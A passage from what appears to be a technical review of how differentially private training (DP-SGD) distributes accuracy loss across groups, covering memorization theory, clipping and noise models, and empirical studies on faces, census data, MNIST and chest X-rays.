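Feldman's theory shows how unevenly this loss of accuracy can fall. He considers a ten-class problem with 5,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and an algorithm whose memorization scores cannot exceed 0.5. With 50,000 training examples, this limit lowers accuracy on new cases by about 1.5 percentage points. With 10,000 examples, it lowers accuracy by about 3.5 points, because more of the subpopulations appear only once. If one dataset combines two groups of these sizes, the same limit lowers accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller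 group. The calculation assumes that one subpopulation's label does not help predict another's, which makes memorization more valuable than it is for real photographs.

### Luo and Li's result

Luo and Li's ordinary network reached 70.14% accuracy, which suggests that their chart shows held-out accuracy, because ordinary networks typically reach 95% to 100% on their training data. Another of their measurements fits the identity. The rank correlation between a photograph's loss (the error that training minimizes) and its memorization score was 0.784 when the network had not trained on the photograph, but only 0.501 when it had. Photographs with high memorization scores are hard for networks that have not trained on them, and training on them hides much of that difficulty.

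Because of this ceiling, the chart could not show large losses at high scores. The top bin of Luo and Li's 21 equal bins covers scores above about 0.95, where held-out accuracy is below 5% even without private training. If private training removed all memorization in that bin, held-out accuracy would still fall by less than 5 points. This figure is approximate because the scores came from different networks.

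An equal proportional loss across all photographs may also explain the chart's general slope. The overall drop of 16 points was 23% of the ordinary network's accuracy. Suppose every photograph lost that same proportion, and that a photograph with a score of $m$ started with a held-out accuracy of $1 - m$. A photograph with a score of 0 would lose 23 points, one with a score of 0.5 would lose 11, and one with a score of 0.9 would lose 2. The largest drops in points would then be at low scores, even though private training reduced accuracy by the same proportion for every photograph. To show that DP-SGD especially harms typical photographs, Luo and Li would need to find a steeper slope than this.

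The identity does not explain the loss itself. A ceiling near 100% only gives typical photographs room to lose accuracy. Networks can get these photographs right without memorizing them, but the private networks got many of them wrong. That harm is real, and a developer who wanted the 16 points back would have to recover most of them from photographs with low or moderate scores. One passage of Luo and Li's study suggests that the loss is concentrated just above a score of zero. The ceiling would not explain that pattern either, because photographs scoring exactly zero have at least as much held-out accuracy to lose.

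### Losses that the ceiling cannot explain

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the choice of measure does not change which test images appear more harmed by private training. The most and least unusual images had about the same accuracy without private training, and the compared sets were equal in size. The most unusual images therefore lost more accuracy per image, lost a larger proportion of their accuracy, and accounted for more of the combined loss.

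This result shows that held-out accuracy does not always make typical examples look worse off, but it is compatible with Luo and Li's chart. Under the identity, images that ordinary networks classify well without training on them would have low memorization scores. Some of the images that lost the most in this experiment could therefore fall in the low-score bins where Luo and Li saw the largest losses.

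A second recent result on test images is weaker evidence. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, trained a network on MNIST at a privacy budget of 3 and displayed digits it classified correctly next to digits it misclassified. The misclassified digits included more badly written ones, which Xu and Chen take as confirmation that private training does more harm to the long tail. But networks trained without privacy also misclassify badly written digits more often, so a comparison with such a network would be necessary to show which mistakes privacy caused.

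### The missing measurement

Researchers could resolve most of the remaining disagreement by measuring both accuracies at each memorization score, for several stated budgets. Luo and Li's design allows this because, for each method, half of their 128 networks trained on any given photograph and half did not. With 64 networks in each half, the standard error for one photograph is at most about 6 percentage points, and averaging over the photographs in a bin would make it much smaller. The experiment would need a new set of private networks for each budget (for example, 1, 3 and 8) and one set of ordinary networks trained on the same subsets.

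The held-out results would show whether typical photographs lose a larger fraction of their accuracy than atypical ones, or lose more points only because they start higher. The training results would show how much memorization disappears at each budget, and how much of that loss exceeds what the guarantee requires. Feldman and Zhang have already identified CIFAR-100 test images that depend on a single memorized training image. Accuracy on those images would show how much of the lost memorization harms anyone outside the training set.

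## Theoretical models of clipping and noise

If many kinds of example appear only once in the training data, a learner that cannot memorize them will make more mistakes on new data. Feldman proved this for every learning algorithm within a simplified model of data, so the result sets a minimum on the accuracy lost to differential privacy, whichever method developers use. Later theories examine how the clipping and noise of DP-SGD distribute the loss of accuracy across groups. Most predict that atypical examples and small groups lose the most accuracy, but typical examples should also lose accuracy under some conditions.

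### The cost of not memorizing

Feldman's basic model reduces the data to $N$ subpopulations, each with a single label. It draws the frequency of each subpopulation at random from a list, such as one that follows Zipf's law, and rescales the frequencies to sum to 1. The learner then receives $n$ random examples. It may also be given the list, but not which frequency belongs to which subpopulation.

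Suppose a subpopulation appears exactly once in the training set. Given that single appearance, its expected frequency is

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. A learner that gets this example wrong will also get future cases from the same subpopulation wrong, and those make up a fraction $\tau_1$ of the data on average. The theorem adds up these costs. A learner's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus $\tau_1$ for every once-seen example that it fails to fit, with similar terms for subpopulations that appear twice or more.

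This formula explains the loss of roughly 7 percentage points in Feldman's Zipf case. In that case, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and a learner that guesses among ten labels gets nine in ten of the once-seen examples wrong. Multiplying 0.47 and 0.9 by the 17% share of once-seen examples gives about 7%.

The result depends on having enough subpopulations with frequencies near $1/n$. In one of Feldman's examples, half the data comes from subpopulations with frequency $1/n$ and the other half from rarer ones with frequency $1/n^2$. About 18% of the training examples are then the only ones from a subpopulation with frequency $1/n$, and about 50% are the only ones from a subpopulation with frequency $1/n^2$. An example that is the only one from its subpopulation therefore has a 27% chance of coming from the more frequent kind, which is useful to memorize. That chance is high enough to make memorizing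 all such examples worthwhile, and a learner that fits only half the training set loses more than 13 points.

If no subpopulation had a frequency near $1/n$, nearly all examples seen only once would come from subpopulations so rare that they hardly ever recur. Feldman shows that ignoring all of these examples could then increase error by as little as $1/n$, or 0.002 percentage points for 50,000 examples, so a long tail alone does not make memorization valuable.

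Differential privacy limits how many once-seen examples a learner can fit. With ten equally likely labels and a budget of 1, the chance of a correct answer is at most 27%, so the learner must miss at least 73% of these examples. In the Zipf case, this adds about 6 percentage points of error. At a budget of 2.3, the inequality allows the learner to fit all of them, so the minimum added error is zero. The Gaussian limit for DP-SGD is still useful at a budget of 8. It allows the chance of a correct answer to rise from 10% to at most 65%, so the learner misses at least 35% of once-seen examples, which adds about 3 points of error.

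A group's variety affects this loss as much as its size does. In Feldman's case of 50,000 examples and memorization scores of at most 0.5, raising the number of subpopulations from 5,000 to 25,000 increases the loss from 1.5 to 3.1 points. With ten classes, this limit on memorization causes the same loss as a privacy budget of about 1.8.

The theorem also covers data with some wrong labels. If the recorded label of an example that appears only once is still the most likely one, the best policy is to memorize that label, even though a few such labels will be wrong.

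For real images, the argument also requires that learning the label of one example changes predictions for most of its subpopulation. Feldman proves this for certain linear classifiers in very high dimensions and expects it to hold for deep networks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare data also helps networks handle new combinations of features, a benefit outside Feldman's model.

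### Splitting a group's loss into clipping and noise

A minimum cost for all private learners does not explain what DP-SGD does to each group. Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, approached this by analysing a single training step. They measure a group's excess loss, which is its average loss under private training minus its loss at the best non-private weights. For a step of size $\eta$, they approximate the part of group $a$'s loss that comes from privacy as

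$$R_a \approx \underbrace{\eta\,\langle g_a,\; g - \bar g\rangle + \text{smaller terms}}_{\text{clipping}} \;+\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 s^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_a)}_{\text{noise}}.$$

Here $g_a$ is the group's average gradient, $g$ is the average gradient over all the data, and $\bar g$ is the same average computed after clipping. The noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient has standard deviation $s$. The Hessian $H_a$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the group's loss, and its trace is the sum of that loss's curvatures along each weight.

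Clipping removes $g - \bar g$ from the average gradient. If this difference points in the same direction as a group's gradient, the step reduces that group's loss less. Groups with large gradients are most at risk because clipping removes more from them.

Noise raises a group's average loss in proportion to the curvature of that loss. If the curvature is $h$, random moves of distance $d$ to either side of a point raise the loss by $hd^2/2$ on average, because the effects of the slope cancel and only the effect of the curvature remains. The same noise therefore raises the loss four times as much for a group whose loss curves four times as sharply.

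For a linear classifier that outputs class probabilities $f_k$, the trace for an example with input $x$ is $\lVert x\rVert^2(1 - \sum_k f_k^2)$. With two classes, the second factor is 0.5 when the prediction is evenly split and about 0.02 when one class gets 99%. If the two inputs are equally long, the same noise does about 25 times as much harm to the example with the evenly split prediction. Tran and colleagues conclude that noise most harms groups close to the decision boundary and groups with large inputs.

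They tested the role of curvature on a simpler private method, which adds noise once to the weights of a trained model. Across repeated runs of logistic regression on two datasets, groups with larger traces tended to have larger excess losses. For DP-SGD, they found that the group with larger gradients lost more on a bank-marketing dataset. Group size was not a main factor in their experiments.

Their formal condition for unequal clipping losses is much less informative. If one group makes up 10% of the data and the other 90%, the condition guarantees that the smaller group loses more only if its average gradient is longer than the sum of 24 times the larger group's and about 26 times the clipping threshold. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so clipping can harm a small group even when the condition is far from met. The proof also assumes a convex loss (one shaped like a single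 bowl), which neural networks do not have.

### Clipping that turns the gradient

Clipping shortens the average gradient and can also change its direction. Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* that the change in direction is the main cause of unequal losses. A developer can compensate for a shorter gradient by taking larger steps, but larger steps don't correct its direction.

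Suppose a batch has two examples and the clipping threshold is 1. The typical example's gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the atypical one's is $(0, 4)$, so their sum is $(1, 4)$. Clipping shortens only the second gradient, to $(0, 1)$, which changes the sum to $(1, 1)$ and turns it 31 degrees towards the typical example's gradient. The table shows how much a small step against each sum would reduce each example's loss, calculated as the inner product of the sum and that example's original gradient.

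| Treatment of the gradients | Sum | Reduction in typical example's loss | Reduction in atypical example's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | (1, 4) | 1 | 16 |
| Clip each one separately | (1, 1) | 1 | 4 |
| Clip separately, then restore the sum's length | (2.9, 2.9) | 2.9 | 11.7 |
| Divide both by 4 | (0.25, 1) | 0.25 | 4 |

Clipping leaves progress on the typical example unchanged but removes three-quarters of the progress on the atypical one. Restoring the update to its original length almost triples progress on the typical example but still leaves less progress on the atypical one than before clipping. Dividing both gradients by 4 instead of clipping them would also bring them within the threshold, and steps four times as large would then recover the original progress on both. Esipova and colleagues built a variant of DP-SGD on this idea.

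Clipping can reverse the direction of a step. Suppose two typical examples each contribute $-1$ to a weight's update and an atypical one contributes $+4$, for a sum of $+2$. Clipping each contribution to magnitude 1 changes the sum to $-1$, so the step increases the atypical example's loss.

Esipova and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by training networks on MNIST digits with the digit 8 made artificially rare. They added no noise and let clipping change either the length of the average gradient or its direction, but not both. Accuracy on the digit 2 was 99.0% with errors in length and 96.8% with errors in direction. On the digit 8, it was 93.5% and 84.1%. Errors in direction therefore reduced accuracy more than errors in length for both digits, and the difference was about four times as large for the rare 8.

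This experiment had no noise, so it cannot show whether direction matters more than noise. Esipova and colleagues argue that it does, because noise averages out over many steps while clipping turns the gradient consistently, so its effect builds up. Noise does average to zero, but according to Tran and colleagues' derivation, it still raises the expected loss of any group whose loss curves upwards on balance. Strong noise could therefore still matter a great deal.

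The theory also describes only one step at a time. Esipova and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions of individual steps do not add up to a group's final excess loss, because the best weights, used as the reference point, change from step to step. On the Adult census data, their condition for unequal direction errors closely predicted the gap between groups at each step, while the earlier condition from Tran and colleagues detected no gap. Both conditions assume a convex loss.

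### Group share and feature strength

Xu and Chen dropped the convexity assumption by studying a small two-layer network that sorts inputs into two classes. Only the first layer is trained. Each input has one patch containing a feature that identifies its class and another containing random background noise. Each class has a common feature and a rare one, and all four features are orthogonal, so learning one doesn't help the network learn another.

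They prove an upper limit on the test loss of each group, where a group consists of the inputs in one class that share a feature. One part of the limit shrinks with more training and another with more data. The third comes from privacy and is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\Lambda\,F}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{C}{\lVert u\rVert + \kappa}, \qquad F = \frac{\lVert u\rVert}{s}.$$

The group's share of the training data is $\gamma$, the length of its feature is $\lVert u\rVert$, and $\kappa$ is the typical length of the background patch. Xu and Chen call $\Lambda$ the clipping factor and $F$ the feature-to-noise ratio. If two groups have equally strong features but make up 90% and 10% of the data, the privacy term is nine times as large for the smaller group.

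Multiplying out the formula gives

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\Lambda\,F} = \frac{s}{C}\cdot\frac{1}{\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{\kappa}{\lVert u\rVert}\right).$$

A feature's strength therefore matters only relative to the background. The threshold $C$ has no effect, because DP-SGD makes its noise proportional to $C$, which keeps the ratio $s/C$ constant. The table applies the formula to the four groups in Xu and Chen's experiment on artificial data, where $\kappa$ is 2.

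| Group | Share of data | Feature length | Privacy term, relative to the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, common feature | 44% | 4 | 1 |
| Class 1, rare feature | 22% | 2 | 2.7 |
| Class 2, common feature | 22% | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Class 2, rare feature | 11% | 0.5 | 13.3 |

In the experiment, groups with stronger features had lower test losses, and the gaps grew as Xu and Chen added more noise. This agrees with the theory but does not separate the effect of feature strength from that of group size, because most of the groups with weaker features were also smaller.

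The model's assumptions determine which group within a class does worse. Xu and Chen assume that more than half of each class has the common feature, and that this feature's length times its frequency exceeds the same product for the rare feature. Together, these assumptions always make the privacy term larger for the rare group. The theory therefore shows how the size of the gap depends on noise, group share and feature strength, but it is not independent evidence that rare groups do worse.

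Xu and Chen also prove a lower limit on the expected test loss, but it is far from the upper limit. The privacy term in the lower limit is proportional to $1/(\gamma F^2)$ and does not contain the clipping factor. If $F$ grows tenfold, this term falls a hundredfold while the privacy term in the upper limit falls tenfold, so the true loss could lie anywhere in a wide range. The lower limit also subtracts an amount that grows as a group's share shrinks, so for a small group in a small dataset it may fall below zero and give no information.

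### Two routes to low error

Zhang and colleagues studied a similar two-layer network but let the second patch carry useful information. Every input in a class contains the same signal and a random pattern whose overall shape is specific to the class. In photographs of cows, for instance, the signal might be the animal's outline and the pattern its surroundings. A network that memorizes the surroundings in its training photographs can recognize new photographs with similar surroundings.

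Their main theorem describes two ways to reach a low test error. A strong common signal is enough for a class as a whole. If the signal is too weak, memorized patterns can still give a low error on what Zhang and colleagues call long-tailed data. Each route has an upper limit on error that falls exponentially with the square of a quantity, after division by a shared measure of interference. For class $k$ with $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples, the two quantities are

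$$\text{signal: } \; n_k\Lambda_k\lVert u_k\rVert^2 - n s\,\lVert u_k\rVert\sqrt{2\log(2/\beta)},$$

$$\text{patterns: } \; L\sqrt{n_k}\,\Lambda_k\lVert A_k^\top A_k\rVert_F - n s\,\sqrt{d + L^2}\,\lVert A_k\rVert_{\mathrm{op}}.$$

The matrix $A_k$ sets the shape of the class's patterns, $d$ is the number of coordinates in a patch, and $\beta$ is the allowed probability that the result fails. The first part of each line measures what the network learns, and the second is the penalty from noise. This penalty grows with $\sqrt{d}$ for memorized patterns but not for the signal. With 1,000 coordinates and $\beta = 0.05$, the factors are about 32 for the patterns and 2.7 for the signal. If $\lVert A_k\rVert_{\mathrm{op}}$, the most the matrix can stretch a vector, equals the length of the signal, the noise penalty is about twelve times as large for memorized patterns as for the signal.

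Adding training examples to a class also increases the signal quantity more than the pattern quantity. If the rest of the formula stays the same, quadrupling the examples quadruples the first part of the signal quantity but only doubles the first part of the pattern quantity.

The term "long-tailed" here refers, unusually, to examples whose patterns match the weights of an ordinarily trained network especially well, with $L$ setting how close the match must be. These examples benefit from patterns that the network has already memorized from other examples, unlike Feldman's rare examples, which resemble few others in the training data.

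Zhang and colleagues conclude that private training harms long-tailed data more than it harms a class as a whole. They start from a case where the upper limits on error for the two are equal without noise, and show that noise raises the limit for long-tailed data faster. But a higher upper limit does not prove a higher error. If one group's error is at most 10% and another's is at most 20%, the true errors could be 9% and 5%. Long-tailed examples also contain the signal common to their class, so a network that has learned this signal well can classify them without using memorized patterns.

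Experiments on artificial data support the mechanism more directly than the comparison of limits does. Networks trained without privacy reached a low test error even when the signal was almost absent, as long as the patterns differed enough between classes. With a privacy budget of 8, networks were nearly as accurate as possible when the signal was strong, but their accuracy fell sharply when it was weak, however distinctive the patterns were. The same researchers measured lower accuracy on unusual real images, which is consistent with this result, although real images do not separate neatly into a signal and a pattern.

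### Applying the theories to real networks

The assumption of orthogonal features is a strong idealization for photographs. Different breeds of dog share fur, ears and outlines, so a network can learn much about a rare breed from the common ones. Shared features should reduce a small group's disadvantage, so the nine-to-one ratio for groups of 90% and 10% may be far too high. Deeper networks can also build new features from old ones, which a network with one trainable layer cannot do.

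Xu and Chen tested the effect of group size on MNIST at a budget of 3. They kept 3,000 training images of every other digit and varied the number of 5s. Accuracy on 5s was 97% with 3,000 images, 96% with 1,000, 93% with 500 and 71% with 100. The direction matches the theory, but a non-private network would also do worse with fewer examples. Without results from a non-private network trained on the same data, the experiment does not show how much of the drop comes from privacy.

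They also tested feature strength by adding a plain border to each image and shrinking the bordered image to the original size, so the object took up less of the picture. At the largest border, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on MNIST and from 58% to 46% on CIFAR-10. Shrinking an object also removes detail, which would make the task harder for any network. This test again had no non-private comparison.

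### When typical examples lose too

Feldman's theorem implies no unavoidable loss on subpopulations that a learner can predict from the rest of the data. If DP-SGD nevertheless fails on a common subpopulation, the loss is large, because a subpopulation that appears 500 times makes up roughly $500/n$ of future cases, about a thousand times the share of one seen once in the Zipf example.

This can happen when the common signal is weak. In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, more noise requires a stronger signal for the same accuracy, and this requirement applies to the whole class. If the signal is too weak, private training loses the main information that typical examples share.

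Xu and Chen's formula allows a larger group to do worse than a smaller one. Suppose one group has 60% of the data and a feature of length 0.5, while another has 40% and a feature of length 4. With the same background as in their experiment, the privacy term is more than twice as large for the larger group. This can happen only between classes, because the model's assumptions rule it out within a class.

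The noise term of Tran and colleagues suggests that noise harms borderline examples most. For their linear classifier, curvature is highest when the predicted probabilities are nearly equal, and low for confident predictions, whether right or wrong. Noise would therefore do less harm to the most typical examples and to atypical ones that the network confidently misclassifies. The greater harm to borderline examples could explain why Luo and Li report in one passage that most of the loss occurs just above a memorization score of zero, since mildly unusual photographs are likely to be close to a decision boundary.

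Luo and Li used a high clipping threshold, which makes this explanation more plausible, because raising the threshold at a fixed noise multiplier reduces the effect of clipping and adds more noise. According to the theories of Tran and colleagues and Esipova and colleagues, the harm should then shift away from groups with large gradients, whereas under Xu and Chen's formula the threshold should not change the privacy term. Training networks at several thresholds with the same noise multiplier would test these predictions.

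## Comparisons of accuracy between groups

Most theories of clipping and noise predict that small groups lose the most accuracy, and the first experiments on neural networks, in 2019, supported this. In later experiments, the larger group lost more accuracy on some datasets, and some private models had gaps between groups no wider than those of ordinary models. The size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers train the private model. In tests from October 2025, careful training narrowed the gap on some datasets but rarely closed it.

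### The 2019 experiments

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared networks trained with and without differential privacy on face photographs, tweets, wildlife photographs and Reddit posts. For the faces, they trained a network to tell men from women, using 29,500 pictures of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Private training lowered accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces, and Berrada and colleagues later put the gap at about 12 percentage points. That figure is uncertain because the 5,000 test images had the same proportions as the training data, so only about 83 showed darker-skinned people. Chance alone could shift accuracy on so few images by several points. The darker-skinned faces also came from a different photo collection, so differences in picture style may have contributed to the gap.

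In a second face experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov avoided that problem by sampling 60,000 images at random from one collection. They trained networks to estimate age and measured accuracy for 72 combinations of age, gender and skin colour. The private network tended to be less accurate on the smaller subgroups, and the largest drops were in subgroups where the ordinary network was already least accurate.

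The tweet task was to classify posts as positive or negative. The data contained 60,000 posts in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Private training was too slow on the original task, so the researchers added an emoji indicating both sentiment and dialect to 90% of the posts. A network could then classify most posts by the emoji alone. At budgets of 3.87 and 8.99, private networks still classified the Standard American English posts almost perfectly but did much worse than the ordinary network on the African-American English posts. This difference may reflect trouble learning rare emojis more than trouble with a dialect.

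The wildlife photographs fell into eight classes, which ranged from 20,574 photographs of birds to 1,119 of ray-finned fish. At a privacy budget of 4.67, the private network nearly matched the ordinary one on the large classes and did significantly worse on the small ones, with exceptions such as the reptiles.

The Reddit experiment used federated learning, in which each user trains a copy of the model on their own posts and a server combines the copies. Clipping and noise applied to each user's whole contribution. The ordinary model predicted the next word correctly 18.3% of the time, and the private models also exceeded 18%. But the private models did worse for people who used 500 to 1,000 different words and much better for people with very small vocabularies, because the models favoured the most common words. The privacy budget was above 10, so the guarantee was weak.

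To look for a cause, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the number of 8s in MNIST from 5,851 to 500. An ordinary network classified 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s correctly. A private network with a budget of about 6.2 classified 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s correctly. Clipping alone and noise alone each gave 93% on the 8s, so most of the harm came from combining them. A random batch of 256 digits contains only two or three 8s. Their average gradient stayed above 100 in length during private training, and clipping cut each 8's gradient to a length of 1, which left a signal too weak to stand out from the noise.

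### When the larger group loses more

A year later, Depeng Xu, Wei Du and Xintao Wu repeated the MNIST experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*. They also trained logistic regression models to predict income from the Adult and Dutch census data. The table shows their results at budgets between 2.7 and 6.6.

| Data | Group | Examples | Accuracy without privacy | Points lost with privacy |
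|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST with few 8s | Digit 8 | 500 | 92.9% | 68.1 |
| | Digit 2 | 5,958 | 99.0% | 7.1 |
| Adult | Women | 14,695 | 91.2% | 2.8 |
| | Men | 30,527 | 76.1% | 7.4 |
| Dutch | Women | 30,147 | 77.4% | 4.7 |
| | Men | 30,273 | 80.1% | 15.3 |
| Dutch with fewer women | Women | 10,000 | 70.6% | 24.0 |
| | Men | 30,000 | 83.4% | 8.6 |

The loss on the 8s was more than three times as large as in the 2019 experiment, although the noise multiplier, clipping threshold, batch size and number of passes through the data were the same. One difference was the learning rate, which sets the length of each training step. It was 0.01 here and 0.05 in 2019. Xu, Du and Wu also tried higher clipping thresholds, which lengthen the steps in a similar way, with the same noise multiplier. With a threshold of 5, the private network lost 11.0 points on the 8s and 1.5 on the 2s, leaving its accuracy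 at 82% and 98%, close to the 2019 figures. Most of the 68-point loss therefore came from steps that were too short, and the privacy guarantee did not require such short steps.

Varying the clipping threshold at a fixed noise multiplier can also distinguish between the rival theories of clipping, but this experiment was inconclusive. The longer steps helped both digits, cutting the loss by 84% on the 8s and 80% on the 2s.

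A simpler explanation of the Adult result than unequal clipping is that the private model predicted a low income for nearly everyone. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reports that 88% of the women and 69% of the men had an income of at most $50,000. The private model's accuracy was 88.4% for women and 68.7% for men, almost exactly what it would be if the model predicted a low income for everyone. Men lost more accuracy because a larger share of them had high incomes. Xu, Du and Wu also tried a baseline remedy that gave more weight to the smaller group. It left both groups' accuracy unchanged to three decimal places, as expected if the model made the same prediction for everyone with or without the reweighting.

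The Dutch results show more clearly that group size matters but does not alone determine which group loses more accuracy. When the numbers of men and women were nearly equal, men lost three times as much accuracy as women, and private training changed the model from slightly more accurate for men to less accurate for men. After Xu, Du and Wu removed two-thirds of the women, women lost nearly three times as much accuracy as men. Accuracy for women fell to 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers.

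In every case, the group that lost more accuracy had larger gradients during private training. This is limited evidence about the cause, because in logistic regression an example's gradient is its prediction error multiplied by its input. Any group whose outcomes a model predicts badly will therefore have large gradients, whatever the reason for the errors. The 2019 experiment that switched clipping and noise on and off separately is better evidence that the two together cause the harm.

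### Mild imbalance and loose budgets

Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020), in *Neither Private Nor Fair*, tested whether the gap also appears when the smaller group is not very small and the privacy guarantee is weak. They trained a network to detect smiles in 30,000 celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset and varied the share of men from 30% down to 0.1%. With 30% men, private training widened the accuracy gap between women and men by about 5 points, both at a budget of 4.98 and at a very loose budget of 16.2. With 0.1% (30 men), it widened the gap by 52 points at the tighter budget and 19 at the looser one.

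Between those extremes, the share of men made little difference. If the gap is about as wide with 30% men as with 1%, the small number of men cannot be the main reason for it, and men's smiles may have been harder for the network to detect. A training run with a majority of men would have tested this explanation, but women were the majority in every run.

At the strictest budget, 1.15, the accuracy gap between groups was closer to the ordinary network's than at the looser budgets, except at the most extreme imbalance. The network had become so unreliable for everyone that there was less room for a difference between groups, so this was not a gain in fairness. With 10% men in the data, overall accuracy at that budget fell from 91.7% to 71.1%, in a task where guessing gives 50%.

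### Pretraining and accurate private models

If poor training causes much of the gap, a private model that is nearly as accurate as an ordinary one should have little or no gap. Berrada and colleagues tested this with their chest X-ray networks, which they had pretrained on public photographs. Their measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a network ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. On MIMIC-CXR, a set of 377,000 X-rays, the AUC was 81.1% without privacy and 79.5% at a budget of 8.

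They defined a group's disparity as the AUC for all patients minus the AUC for that group, and compared groups by age, sex, race, type of insurance and some combinations of these. Averaged over 20 training runs, the disparities were similar in private and ordinary networks, and the differences in disparity between the two kinds of network centred on zero for both small and large groups. Results for age and sex were similar on a second X-ray dataset.

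The result does not hold for every comparison. On MIMIC-CXR, the largest disparities by race and sex were larger with privacy than without it, but those by age and insurance were smaller. Stricter budgets tended to increase the largest disparities.

Pretraining alone cannot explain why these gaps were so small. The face networks in the 2019 experiments and the smile detector of Farrand and colleagues were also pretrained on public photographs, yet private training still widened their gaps. Those networks trained on tens of thousands of private images, in batches of 256 and 32, whereas the X-ray network trained on about 259,000 images in batches of 4,096. With more data, the same privacy budget reduces accuracy less, and larger batches make the noise smaller relative to the signal. On MNIST, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had found that larger batches narrowed the gap but also increased the privacy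 budget.

Berrada and colleagues argue that wide accuracy gaps result mainly from low overall accuracy. Among CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, a private one with 81% accuracy at a budget of 8 had wider gaps between classes than an ordinary one with 93%. But when they stopped ordinary training early, at about 80% accuracy, the ordinary network had about the same accuracy on its worst class as the private one.

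This comparison shows only that private training spreads accuracy across classes no less equally than another way of producing a mediocre model. The comparison that matters to the people affected is between a private model and a fully trained ordinary one, and a hospital choosing between those would still find that privacy reduced accuracy more for some classes than for others.

Private networks can do worse on very small classes than ordinary networks with the same overall accuracy. When Berrada and colleagues kept only 10% of the cat images, about 500, the private network never predicted "cat", although it was right about 75% of the time overall. Cars are much easier to recognize. With 25% or 50% of the car images, private and ordinary networks of the same overall accuracy did equally well on cars, but with 10% the ordinary network did much better.

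The same experiments give two reasons for caution about older studies. Across 50 private networks that differed only in their random starting points and noise, accuracy on each class varied so much that it was unclear which class was worst. In a comparison of one private network with one ordinary network, this variation could look like a disparity. Averaging the network's weights over many training steps made the measurements more stable. The order of difficulty also changed with the budget. Deer were harder than dogs at budgets below 4 and easier at budgets above 4, so a developer who tested a strict budget and then collected more pictures of deer might be helping the wrong class if the final budget were looser.

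### Tuning the private model

De Oliveira and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the gap resulted largely from bad settings. Earlier studies had often chosen hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, for an ordinary network and reused them for the private one. They argued that private training does not necessarily widen the gaps between groups if the private network is tuned separately. The 2019 MNIST experiment is an early counterexample, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had picked the learning rate that worked best for the private network and accuracy on the 8s still fell by 20 points.

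Demelius and colleagues reanalysed the 2023 results and found them less clear than the conclusion suggested. Without tuning, private training had significantly widened the AUC gap on only two of five datasets. Tuning removed the increase on one of these, an income dataset, but did not reduce it on the other, Adult.

They then ran their own test on six datasets at a budget of 5. They trained small networks from scratch and compared three versions on each dataset:

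- an ordinary network with the settings that gave it the best performance
- a private network with those same settings and the best of three clipping thresholds
- a private network with settings chosen for its own performance

Demelius and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size, number of passes, activation function and optimizer. On the smaller datasets, they tried all 128 combinations for the ordinary network and all 384 for the private one, which also used the three thresholds. On the larger datasets, they sampled 50 combinations for the ordinary network and 150 for the private one. They trained each version five times and used a statistical test to decide whether a gap had changed.

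| Dataset and groups | Accuracy gap with reused settings | Accuracy gap after tuning | AUC gap with reused settings | AUC gap after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), men and women | Wider | Narrowed | No clear change | No clear change |
| LSAC (bar exam results), men and women | No clear change | Narrowed | No clear change | No clear change |
| Compas (re-arrest), men and women | Wider | Closed | Wider | Closed |
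| ACSEmployment (having a job), people with and without difficulty seeing | No clear change | No clear change | Wider | No clear change |
| CelebA (gender), faces with and without glasses | Wider | No clear change | Wider | Narrowed |
| MNIST, digit 2 and a rare digit 8 | Wider | No clear change | Wider | No clear change |

The columns on reused settings compare the private network with the ordinary one, and the columns on tuning compare the two private networks. "Closed" means that the tuned private network's gap was no longer significantly wider than the ordinary network's. By either measure, private training widened the gap on four datasets, and tuning closed it only on Compas. Tuning did not reliably make the groups equal, but it is still worth doing because it made the private network more accurate on all six datasets.

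The table also shows that a study's conclusion can depend on its measure. On Adult, private training widened the accuracy gap but not the AUC gap, and on ACSEmployment the reverse happened. AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, while accuracy also depends on the threshold that separates a yes from a no. A threshold that works badly for one group can therefore widen the accuracy gap without affecting the AUC gap. The reassuring X-ray results used AUC, so they do not rule out unequal accuracy once doctors act on the predictions.

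The overall pattern is more reliable than the individual entries. With five runs per version, the test could easily have missed a real change. Demelius and colleagues also did not correct for running many tests, so a few of the changes they found may be due to chance.

Across all the settings, private networks with high accuracy usually had smaller accuracy gaps between groups than those with low accuracy, and the gaps varied little among the most accurate ones. Choosing settings for fairness as well as accuracy would therefore have done little to narrow the gaps. Reusing the ordinary network's settings was riskier, because some of them worked well with privacy but others led to low accuracy and wide gaps.

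Tuning can also leak information that the stated budget does not count, because every trial run uses the private data and the choice of the best settings can reveal something about it. A budget of 5 covers a single training run, not a search through 384 runs. Methods for private tuning are at an early stage, but attacks suggest that the leakage in practice is far below the theoretical limit.

### Remedies that need group labels

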